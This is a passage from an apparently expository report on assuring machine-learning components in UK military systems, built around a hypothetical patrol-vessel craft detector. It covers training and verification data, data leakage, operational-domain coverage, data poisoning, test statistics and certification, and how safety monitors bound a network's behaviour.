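| 160 | Where possible, collect verification data separately, and cover the breadth of the ODD, including edge cases inside, on and beyond its boundary | Should |
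| 161 | Assure and record provenance from collection until the AI takes in the data | Must |
| 162 | Control versions of all data that influence the AI's output, including metadata, as strictly as versions of the AI | Must |
| 163 | Take care to validate synthetic data from the perspective of the AI | Should |
| 168 | Give a model at least the classification of the data behind it, and consider whether combining data raises it | Must |

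Record-keeping is compulsory, but the four properties are only recommended, so a team could obey every "must" in the table with well-documented but unsuitable images. Paragraph 144 partly addresses this problem by requiring a demonstration that also covers the data requirements.

Provenance for the detector would include each image's time, location and camera, who labelled it, and under which instructions. Configuration control links those records to a particular model. If the labelling instructions change in March to include paddleboards, the team needs to know which images predate the change and which version of the data produced the network now on the vessel. Otherwise it can't tell whether a missed paddleboard results from a failure to learn or from the old instructions.

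### Why matching subsets prove little

Paragraphs 159 and 160 describe two ways to obtain verification data, one of which produces much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a team films the sea for one summer, collects 60,000 images and divides them randomly into a training set of 40,000 and two other sets of 10,000 each. Because the division is random, the sets will closely match. If 12% of all the images show kayaks, the share in a set of 10,000 will typically differ from that by only about 0.3 percentage points.

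The check in paragraph 159 can still find a bad division, such as one that puts all the August images in one set. But it can't reveal that the whole collection lacks low winter sun, since all three sets lack it. The network could pass the final test without being trained or tested on winter conditions. To show that the images represent the sea, the team has to compare them with outside data, such as wave buoy records and traffic surveys from all four seasons.

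Test data collected separately, by another crew and in another season, is less likely to repeat the gaps in the training data. The ministry recommends separate collection only "where possible", which is understandable given the cost, but a team that splits one collection into training and test data should make a weaker claim.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to measure how well a data set represents its ODD. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the intended share *P* of each condition with its share *Q* in the data:

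*D* = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

A perfect match gives a *D* of zero. If the sea is calm 50% of the time, slight 30% and moderate 20%, but the images are 80% calm, 18% slight and 2% moderate, the data cover all three sea states in badly wrong proportions. *D* is then about 0.38, which is "poor" on their scale.

Stefani and colleagues found this problem in simulated encounters between aircraft. The data filled about 90% of the intervals for relative altitude but clustered where the aircraft were within 500 feet of the same altitude, whereas the intended distribution was much wider. The divergence was 1.04, which is a clear fail. The same data were "good" by a second measure, Cramér's V, so the choice of measure can change the verdict. The intended distribution was also an expert assumption, because they had no representative flight data. For the patrol vessel, a measured distribution of sea states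 would make the result much more persuasive.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training data contain information about the test data that the system would not have in real use. If the team divides the vessel's images randomly, one image of a red kayak may go into the training data and the next, taken half a second later, into the verification data. The network can then score well by memorising that kayak and the water around it.

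In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leakage on networks that identify types of ship from underwater sound. They compared dividing the recordings at random with keeping all recordings of each ship in the same set. On the public data set VTUAD, one network's accuracy was 82% after random division but 35% when the test ships were new to it. On another public data set, DeepShip, its accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. In their own data set, leakage also changed which type of network scored highest, so a team could choose the wrong model as well as overstate its accuracy.

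Camera data have the same problem. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), a detector of rubbish in rivers had a mean average precision of 0.672 when the researchers split the images randomly between training and test sets. This fell to 0.261 when they kept related images in the same set.

Part of a drop like this may come from distribution shift, in which the test conditions differ from the training conditions. *Protocol before progress* (2026), a study of ship-track prediction, distinguishes this from leakage. It also accepts that it is sometimes proper for the same vessels to appear in both the training and test sets. If the patrol vessel meets the same 30 fishing boats every day, it is reasonable to test the detector on those boats, provided that the safety case makes no claim about unfamiliar ones.

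Teams usually prevent leakage by keeping related images together when they split a data set. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) sorted 220 marina images into 182 recording sequences and kept each sequence whole. *SEALECT* (2026), which describes a system for retrieving images of vessels, lacked consistent sequence labels, so it used software to find near-duplicates and removed 630 training images that closely resembled test images. That method depends on the chosen similarity threshold. With the provenance records that paragraph 161 requires, a team can group images by date, place and camera without guessing.

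A team that finds leakage before anyone uses the scores can divide the images again and retrain the network. If the developers have already used the scores, the team needs new verification data. Retraining removes the leaked images' influence on the weights, but the developers may also have chosen the network, the alert threshold and the labelling instructions because these worked well on those images.

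A verification team's data also becomes weaker evidence each time the team tells the developers which craft the network missed, because the developers can then adjust the system to find those craft. The team can slow this down by reporting only pass or fail, or by dividing its data into sealed batches and replacing a batch after each detailed report.

### Covering the operational design domain

Suppose the detector's ODD has 6 sea states, 4 levels of visibility, 5 types of craft, 4 ranges and 3 levels of light. The number of combinations is

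6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440

A team that wants 100 encounters in each combination needs 144,000 in total. Staging 20 a day would take almost 20 years. (Whether 100 is enough is a separate statistical question.) The team can reduce the total in several steps, each of which adds an assumption.

| Step | Encounters left | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Record each craft at all four ranges as it approaches | 36,000 | The other conditions stay the same throughout the approach. |
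| Merge the six sea states into three | 18,000 | The network performs equally well in the merged states. |
| Test 20 combinations that include every pair of conditions | 2,000 | No failure needs three or more conditions to occur together. |
| Simulate half of the remaining encounters | 1,000 at sea | The simulator reproduces whatever the network relies on. |

Recording each approach at all four ranges is the safest way to reduce testing, and it suits a requirement that concerns whole encounters. The team can check the merger of sea states by sampling a few encounters in each of the original six. Testing only pairs of conditions is riskier, because 20 tests can include at most 20 of the 45 combinations of sea state, craft type and light that remain after the merger. If the network misses grey dinghies only in moderate seas at dusk, the tests might not reveal it.

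Removing combinations that seem unlikely, such as a kayak in a rough sea, can also exclude dangerous situations from the data set. Few people would choose to paddle in a rough sea, but a kayaker caught by a sudden change in the weather is in particular danger and may be unable to get out of the vessel's way.

A large number of records does not guarantee good coverage. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, an earlier study of aircraft collision avoidance, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered only 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%. They had already reduced the number of combinations from 55 million, partly by assuming that the other aircraft flew level.

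They then removed states in which the aircraft could not reach each other in time, and states in which they were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2.6%. The first exclusion follows from the maximum climb rate. The second seems harder to justify, because a pilot who is moving away can turn back. A combination counted as covered if it had a single data point, so even full coverage would show only that somebody had tested the system at least once in each combination.

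The 2025 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club guidance recommends that test data also cover the hazards in the hazard log. For the detector, that would mean testing with salt on the lens, even if salt is not one of the five conditions in the grid. The same edition acknowledges that no ALARP principle for data is generally agreed. A team deciding whether to stop collecting images therefore has little established practice to follow and must develop its own justification.

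### Synthetic images

Simulation can supply cases that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to stage, but the ministry warns in paragraph 163 that AI can rely on different features from those a person would notice. A rendered kayak may look perfect to an engineer but have unnaturally sharp edges where the software placed it on the water. A network could use those edges to find every rendered kayak and then miss real ones.

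One way to check the simulator is to recreate 200 real encounters in it and see whether the network misses the same craft. If the network misses 20 craft in the real encounters and 20 in the simulated ones, but only two are the same, the simulator is not reproducing the causes of failure, even though the totals agree.

The club also advises teams not to use the same simulators and mathematical models for training and verification data. If a shared simulator makes every wave too smooth, both the training and the final test will be too easy. Synthetic images are therefore easier to justify for training than for final verification, because a later test at sea can expose faults in the training images. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed how to show that synthetic data suit the real operating environment as an open problem.

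### War and deliberate deception

Peacetime recordings contain few examples of burning fuel, smoke screens, floating wreckage or a camera damaged by an explosion, so the team might stage some of these conditions and simulate others. If neither is convincing, it could exclude smoke from the ODD or require a human lookout whenever smoke is present.

Average performance is a poor guide to safety when there is an adversary. Suppose the network fails in 14 of the 1,440 combinations. Ordinary boats might rarely meet those conditions, but an attacker who learns about them can choose them every time. The attacker can also create new conditions by painting a boat to match the waves or covering it with fishing nets. A separate team should therefore try to deceive the detector, and its successful disguises should go into later data sets, though some disguises will always remain untested.

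Data poisoning is an attack on the data set. An attacker might add images of boats with a small orange patch on the bow and leave the boats unlabelled. This could create a backdoor, where the network ignores any boat with such a patch but performs normally on all others. Randomly dividing the data set into training and verification data makes the backdoor harder to detect, because some poisoned images end up in the verification data, where the missing labels make the network's failure look correct.

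Inspecting a sample may not reveal the attack either. If 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even an inspector who sees a poisoned image may take it for an ordinary labelling mistake.

The ministry requires teams to analyse the risk of poisoning as early as practicable and to assure the provenance of all training and test data, including data from suppliers. Ashmore and colleagues recommend trusted sources and strong protection while data are in transit, because their survey listed detecting hidden backdoors as another open problem. A digital fingerprint of each file can show whether anyone has changed it since its owner recorded the fingerprint, but not whether the file was safe before then, so a separately collected and labelled verification set remains valuable.

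### Evidence that reviewers cannot see

Classified data make independent review harder. If a team adds 200 secret infrared images of an adversary's boats to 100,000 unclassified images, under paragraph 168 the whole model must be classified as at least secret. Combining data can also raise the classification, because thousands of individually harmless images might together reveal where the vessel patrols. A list of the craft that the detector misses would help a reviewer, but it would also show an enemy how to approach undetected.

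Reviewers who have security clearance and are independent of the project can inspect the images. Others could receive the number of encounters in each combination and the results of the labelling checks. They could then see if a combination had no encounters, but not that the labellers had included wakes in their boxes.

Another option is to train the network only on unclassified images and reserve the secret ones for verification. Paragraph 168 applies to models "developed using security classified data", so the model might stay unclassified even if the test results did not. More experts could then examine it, but the network could not learn from the images of the boats it most needs to recognise.

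## How much testing is enough

Testing matters more for learned models than for ordinary software. In paragraph 60 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a model made a particular decision, and relies on testing to show how risky the model is overall. Under paragraph 76, teams must set performance targets for an AI component and demonstrate them with confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". The ministry does not quantify this requirement, but teams can use statistics to do so.

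### Testing without a failure

The patrol vessel's detector is allowed to miss at most 0.5% of the small craft that radar has missed. If its true miss rate for these craft is *p*, and each encounter with one is an independent trial, the chance that it misses none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A team that sees no misses may have a good network, or it may have been lucky with a bad one. To claim a miss rate below *p* with 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials that a network with a miss rate of *p* would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time. If α stands for that 5%, then

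(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, so *n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

The table gives the results, along with the number of trials needed if the network misses one craft.

| Miss rate to rule out | 95% confidence, no misses | 95% confidence, one miss | 99% confidence, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the figures in the first column are close to 3 divided by *p*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces an annex to IEC 61508 that has the same figures in round numbers. Making the target ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

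The vessel would have only two such encounters a year in service, so 598 of them would take 299 years. The team could feasibly stage them in 30 days, at 20 a day, but this would test only the overall miss rate. If the team staged 100 encounters in one combination of sea state, light and craft, and the network missed none, the team could conclude only that the miss rate in that combination was below about 3%.

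### What one miss costs

After one miss in 598 encounters, the team can claim only that the miss rate is below about 0.8%. To claim a rate below 0.5% again, it would need a total of 947 encounters with no second miss.

The team should decide before testing how many misses it will allow. Suppose it plans for 598 encounters with no misses, then adds another 349 if the network misses one. A network that misses exactly 0.5% of craft would pass the original test 5.0% of the time. With the added encounters it would pass 7.6% of the time, so the team could no longer claim 95% confidence.

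A test that allows no misses also rejects many good networks. A network that misses only 0.1% of craft, five times better than required, has a 55% chance of getting through 598 encounters without a miss. If the team plans from the start for 947 encounters and allows one miss, the same network has a 76% chance of passing. The longer test takes another 17 or 18 days at sea, which may be preferable to rejecting a good network and starting again.

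Developers will usually want to fix whatever caused a miss. Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to software restarts the count, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results. Keeping them is hard to justify for a neural network, because retraining can have side effects.

### Video frames are not independent trials

The formula applies only to independent images, and successive images from a camera are not independent because they show the same kayak in the same light. A camera that takes two images a second collects 30,000 in a little over four hours. Even if the network marked every craft correctly in all 30,000, they would not support the miss rate below 0.01% per image that the formula gives.

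Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between any two images in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. For groups of *m* images, correlation multiplies the variance of the average result by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of images by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent images. If the 30,000 images come from 300 encounters with 100 images each, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 50.5 and the images are equivalent to about 594 independent ones. They support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.5%, not below 0.01%. A faster camera would barely help, because when ρ is 0.5 each encounter is equivalent to at most two independent images, however many the camera takes. The 300 encounters are therefore equivalent to at most 600.

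When there are no failures, the factor is only an approximation, and the team cannot estimate ρ because all the results are the same. The team could instead estimate ρ from an earlier network that missed some craft, or count each encounter as one trial.

Whole encounters can be correlated too. If the team stages 20 a day with the same dinghy in the same weather, even a ρ of 0.1 multiplies the number of encounters needed by 2.9, from 598 to about 1,735. At that rate, testing would take 87 days at sea instead of 30. Changing the boat, crew and course between encounters would probably lower ρ and shorten the testing.

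### Very low failure rates

For the most dangerous functions, it is impossible to run enough trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

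NASA's Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict a program's future reliability from how quickly its failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% by the sixth stage of debugging. By extrapolation, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

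The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that rarely receives an input. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. For the detector, a computer can replay a month of recordings in hours, but this creates no new encounters, so testing is still limited by the number of different craft and conditions in the recordings.

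*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a rule of thumb. If a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for as long again before it fails. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of surviving another 10,000 is one in 11. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours or have very strong evidence from other sources.

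They also found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testing had taken 22 times as long as the program's estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th, 70 times as long. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

Testing can still be useful for defence despite Butler and Finelli's result. Tests can show whether the detector meets its 0.5% limit, which can be that high because radar and the other boats' own efforts prevent most collisions. A function with no other safeguard may need a limit too strict for any test programme to support.

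### Using evidence from before the tests

Teams usually know something about a model before the final test, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. An assessor first states a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is, and then updates it with the test results. But few assessors could honestly give a full distribution. They might only be able to say that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that infinitely many distributions fit such a statement.

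Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of these distributions gives the most pessimistic answer. For the detector, that distribution puts the 90% at a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, the worst value the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the limit of 0.5%, because a network that is barely too bad is the hardest to catch. After *n* encounters without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the network meets the limit is at least

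0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 187 encounters, compared with 598 for testing alone. If the assessor had been only 50% confident at the start, it would take 734. That is more than 598 partly because confidence in the earlier calculation means how often the test would catch a bad network, whereas here it means how strongly the assessor should believe in the network under test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that with more detailed prior evidence, the method becomes less pessimistic and its results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference.

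The saving of 411 encounters depends entirely on the 90% confidence, which must come from evidence other than the tests, such as a track record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who knows only that a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight earlier networks with miss rates below 0.1% would justify 90% confidence in a ninth. But the earlier networks would have to be similar to the ninth and built for similar waters, and someone must have established their miss rates. Few teams working with learned models have such a record.

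Even a small doubt can dominate the result. In Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who doesn't know which kind of airliner it is faces a risk of about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is 10,000 times the advertised figure. Strigini's remedy is a "backup claim", a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If engineers could be sure that the bad models were no worse than 10⁻⁴, the passenger's risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. A safety case is therefore stronger if it includes evidence that would be redundant if the main argument were certainly right.

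The simple version of the method still assumes independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) removes this assumption by having the assessor also state how confident they are that the tests are correlated. Under some of the beliefs examined in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor's confidence in the program must eventually fall as the failure-free tests continue. One explanation is that an extremely long run of successes could mean either that the program is reliable or that each test merely repeats the last. Someone who sees the detector pass 100,000 tests should perhaps check whether the tests are varied enough to make it fail.

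### From missed images to accidents

A network's error rate can be far higher than the accident rate of the system that uses it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows this for an aircraft emergency braking system. As the aircraft taxis toward a "No Entry" sign, a neural network checks 12 camera images for the sign. If the network detects it in at least six, the system confirms the sign and can alert the crew.

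The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. If the network's errors are independent between images, the network can miss the sign in 10% of images and the system will still meet this limit. The system fails only when the network misses the sign in at least seven of the 12 images, which at that rate would happen about once in 20,000 approaches. The tolerable error rate per image is 500 times the tolerable failure rate of the system.

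But the images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the system now fails to confirm about 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit. Pai therefore assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the system with realistic, correlated images.

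This seems right, but it means that engineers cannot show that the system is safe by meeting the requirement for single images. They have to test whole approaches to signs, and by the zero-failure formula they would need 14,978 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai's figure of 26,393 samples is instead the number of independent images they need to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

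A missed sign does not necessarily lead to an accident, because the pilot is supposed to be watching for signs. The alert matters mainly when the pilot is distracted, so the safety analysis rates a missing alert as minor. But if the camera and the pilot both struggle with faded signs, the alert will tend to be missing when the pilot needs it most.

Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms, which can require a much lower error rate per image. The patrol vessel depends on its detector to avoid a collision only twice a year, but the detector could report a non-existent craft at any moment. If the vessel operates all year, its camera takes about 63 million images, so a limit of ten unnecessary turns a year allows one per 6.3 million images. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, the team would need about 109 days of operation at sea without an unnecessary turn.

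### At least as good as people

Many AI systems replace people who have a known failure rate. Paragraph 77 of JSP 936 suggests that, if that rate is still acceptable, a team may be able to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE), meaning that it performs at least as well overall as what it replaces. The ministry says only that the principle "may be appropriate".

Suppose that the ministry dropped the 0.5% limit and asked only that the detector match human lookouts, who miss 2% of craft in all conditions. The network misses 40% of craft in the glare of a low sun, which accounts for 2% of encounters, and 0.2% in all other conditions. Its overall miss rate is

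0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 1.0%

The network misses half as many craft as the lookouts, so on average it passes. In glare it misses 20 times as many.

There is a serious argument for accepting it. In a thousand encounters it would miss about 10 craft, while the lookouts would miss 20, so rejecting it because of the glare would leave more people in danger. Human lookouts also have weaknesses, such as fatigue, which people tolerate because they are familiar.

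The average depends on how often glare occurs, though. If glare made up more than about 4.5% of encounters, perhaps because the vessel patrolled westwards on winter evenings, the network would miss more craft than the lookouts. An enemy could approach from the direction of the sun every time. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that nobody can fully know how often each kind of input will occur in a complex environment, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

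The network could also fail the ALARP test. If the vessel handed over to human lookouts whenever the sun was low, the overall miss rate would fall to about 0.24%, a quarter of the network's rate alone. The ministry should do this unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, even though the network beats the lookouts on average. Engineers at the consultancy Adelard take a similar view in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator. They think AI is unlikely to outperform an existing solution on every input, and that a marginal gain on some inputs is unlikely to justify its use, particularly if nobody can identify all the cases where it will fail.

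They also warn that identical AI systems can all fail for the same reason. Twenty vessels with human crews will have some alert lookouts and some tired ones, but 20 copies of the network will all struggle in the same glare. An average over all encounters doesn't show this difference.

A team can make the GALE rule safer by applying it to each important condition as well as to the average. Burton lists limits of this kind, including an equal spread of errors across types of input and a maximum number of errors in a row. The team first has to find the weak condition, which random testing can miss. If a dangerous kind of glare made up 0.1% of encounters, a random set of 598 encounters would have a 55% chance of containing none.

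The human failure rate is uncertain too. If lookouts missed ten craft in a trial of 500, their measured miss rate would be 2%, but their true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.1%. A network with a true miss rate of 1.5% might therefore miss more craft than the lookouts it replaced.

### Whether the numbers give false precision

Some engineers reject failure rates for software because software does not fail at random as worn parts do. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 successful runs, a tester would be very confident in the program, but the next run would fail. Another program might run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020 because its programmers forgot about leap years. The aircraft software standard DO-178C does not assign failure rates, and it states that the available methods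 of predicting them do not deserve confidence.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples violate the statistical model's conditions. The formula assumes every trial has the same chance of failure, which is false for a program with a counter. Littlewood and Strigini also defended the use of probability, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

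Ladkin's reply is a better defence of the mathematics than of its use in practice, because a tester who doesn't know about the counter has no reason to think that the model is invalid. On the patrol vessel, the objection applies more to the tracking code, which keeps a memory, than to the network. The network has fixed weights and no memory, so an earlier image cannot affect how it treats the next one. The changing environment is a bigger problem, since a network tested in summer may fail in the first winter fog, as software may fail on its first leap day.

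The argument for numerical targets is that decisions about risk already depend on numbers. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argued that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers set them for everything else. Even a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour has a practical meaning, since it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. The patrol vessel's team needed a target to discover that a network with a respectable overall score would cause a collision every 12 years.

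Numbers are more reliable for rejecting a claim than for proving one. A supplier might say that its detector finds 99.99% of craft and offer 2,000 encounters without a miss as evidence. Those results support only about 99.85%. The supplier cannot defend the claim by arguing that the trials were correlated or that conditions at sea may differ, because both would weaken it further. It would need other evidence to justify the higher figure.

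A passing result is less conclusive than a failing one because it depends on assumptions that the test did not check. For example, if the staged encounters were easier than real ones, staging more of them in the same way would not reveal the difference. The team would learn more by filming real traffic and comparing it with the staged encounters. If the team still has doubts, it needs to limit the harm from a miss, perhaps by lowering the speed or adding a separate safety monitor.

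## What military aviation does when the evidence falls short

An assurance deficit is a gap in the evidence or argument that leaves a safety claim less certain than it needs to be. A team can often close the gap with more work, but with learned systems some deficits remain after the team has done everything practicable. Somebody then has to decide whether to forbid the system or allow it with restrictions. For British military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the aviation regulator within the Defence Safety Authority, sets the rules for that decision. The government set up the MAA after the Nimrod inquiry.

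### Two notices, 20 months apart

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) set out its first position on AI in February 2024, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*. It replaced this in October 2025 with *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*.

| | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety-critical systems with a direct influence on flight path, propulsion or safety features | Safety-related systems with any influence on these |
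| View of AI | "Inherently non-deterministic" | "Conceptually the same" as any other way of developing a system |
| Evidence where no standard fits | Trials, testing and evaluation | Trials, testing and analysis, plus monitoring in service for counter-evidence |
| Standards | The MAA is working on a full set with industry and operators | Applicants should consider a list of outside guidance |
| Getting agreement | Talk to the MAA as early as possible | A separate route for each of three kinds of equipment |

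The 2024 description of AI was misleading. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, but engineers cannot work out from its design what it will do with a new image.

The MAA's 2025 position allows AI but requires as much assurance for a learned engine controller as for a hand-written one. Acceptance depends on the quantity and type of evidence. The MAA also accepts that some risks from AI are hard to quantify, and asks applicants to include that uncertainty in the safety case. For example, if engineers estimate that the controller will shut down the engine once in 100,000 flight hours but cannot rule out once in 1,000, they should work through the consequences of both rates. The higher rate might be tolerable for an aircraft with a second engine, but not for a single-engined aircraft over a city.

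The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), a web page last updated in August 2026, lists no later notice on AI and states that such notices are not regulatory requirements. In its work programme for 2026/27, the Military Aviation Authority (2026) plans more guidance on AI and autonomy, which it expects to be advisory. The promise of a full set of military standards no longer appears.

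### Agreeing the approach before building the system

For certified aircraft, the MAA advises the applicant to raise a Military Certification Review Item. This is a formal record of a question that the existing certification rules do not settle, together with the applicant's proposed approach, which the MAA must then agree. An applicant with a learned engine controller might propose how to check the training data, which tests to run, and what will protect the engine if the controller fails.

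Collins Aerospace, an American supplier, went through a similar process with the US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The company had built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins sent the FAA a paper on the network's design, ODD, training data, training process and test results, and the two then agreed what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's account of its own success.

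It was also an easy case, because the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm that could supply correct answers for comparison, and the pilot could ignore its advice. The altitude adviser was level D on civil aviation's scale of development assurance levels (DALs), which runs from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error would not affect safety.

For uncrewed aircraft that fly without certification, the MAA adjusts its scrutiny to the aircraft's technical characteristics, its intended use and the risk to other people's lives. A small drone that carries supplies across an empty range needs less evidence than a large one that flies over towns. Applicants can assess the risk with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method from an international group of drone regulators. The MAA has no special form for AI, but it recommends contacting it early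 to agree an approach.

Air traffic equipment has its own form, the Air Traffic Management Assurance Review Item. The applicant should raise one for new equipment that contains AI, and for any modification that adds AI to equipment in service. The MAA expects such equipment to include virtual "co-controllers" that help people spot aircraft on converging courses and keep them apart.

Early agreement protects the applicant from discovering too late that the regulator wants evidence nobody kept. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific civil authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly recommends early technical discussions that bind neither side. An informal discussion can reveal a problem, but only a written agreement gives the applicant much protection if the regulator's staff change.

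### Restricting the system

The MAA recommends that early applications use supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, and that the model stay fixed after training. Because the model does not change, the evidence collected before approval still describes the model that flies. Systems that keep adapting in service would bring "significant certification challenges".

The model should also have a defined operational design domain (ODD), which lets an applicant exclude conditions for which it has little evidence. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) works through a hypothetical detector that finds the receiving aircraft in images from a tanker's refuelling cameras. Its ODD includes only F-15s and F-16s, in clear or cloudy skies, over sea or desert. The supplier therefore needs no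 images of refuelling over snow, as long as the air force does not use the detector there.

Because of secrecy, the customer may be unable to tell the supplier where the tanker will fly, so the operational design domain (ODD) may be wrong from the start. De Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space suggest involving the customer in training the model.

Designers can also give the AI a less critical role. In the refuelling example, an error could have only minor safety effects, so the detector is level D. In a second example, a system that recognises military targets from an uncrewed aircraft is level E because a human operator makes the decisions. That rating depends on the operator actually checking each target. It also covers the safety of the aircraft, not the harm that misidentifying a target could cause.

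Where an uncrewed aircraft contains an adaptive system, the Military Aviation Authority expects an assurance deficit and suggests manual overrides, "kill" switches and limits on operations. These measures need evidence too. For example, an uncrewed cargo aircraft that begins to descend at 10 metres a second from a height of 150 metres will hit the ground in 15 seconds. If the operator takes eight seconds to notice, the radio link adds two and the aircraft needs six to recover, the override comes a second too late. A kill switch that cuts the engine might be acceptable over an empty sea, but over a town it could itself cause a crash that harms people on the ground.

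### How a monitor moves the burden of evidence

The MAA also suggests safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques" to keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. Suppose a neural network plans the cargo aircraft's path through valleys. A short conventional program compares each planned path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the program rejects it and a conventional autopilot climbs to a safe height.

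Suppose the aircraft may follow a dangerous path at most once in 10 million flight hours. To show this for the network alone, with 95% confidence, the team would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous path. With the monitor, the rate becomes

P(the network plans a dangerous path) × P(the monitor misses it, given that the network planned it)

If the network plans a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such path in 10,000, the rate of undetected dangerous paths is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the target. The team needs about 3,000 hours without a dangerous path to support the claim about the network. To support the claim about the monitor, the team needs to test it on about 30,000 dangerous paths, which a computer can generate in an afternoon, and the monitor must catch them all.

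The second probability is conditional, however, so the monitor has to catch the paths on which this network fails. Suppose that in 1% of those cases the network failed because enemy jamming of satellite navigation had given the aircraft the wrong position. The monitor looks up the same wrong position on its map and approves the path. The dangerous rate is then at least 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times the limit. The generated paths would not reveal this if they all assumed a correct position.

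Waiting for the network to produce 30,000 dangerous paths of its own, at one per 1,000 hours, would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the network without a monitor. The monitor therefore reduces testing only if the engineers can argue from the design that it and the network will not fail together. They might give the monitor its own computer and power supply, and a radar altimeter, which does not depend on satellite navigation. But the altimeter measures only height above the ground directly below, so the aircraft would need a larger margin from rising ground ahead.

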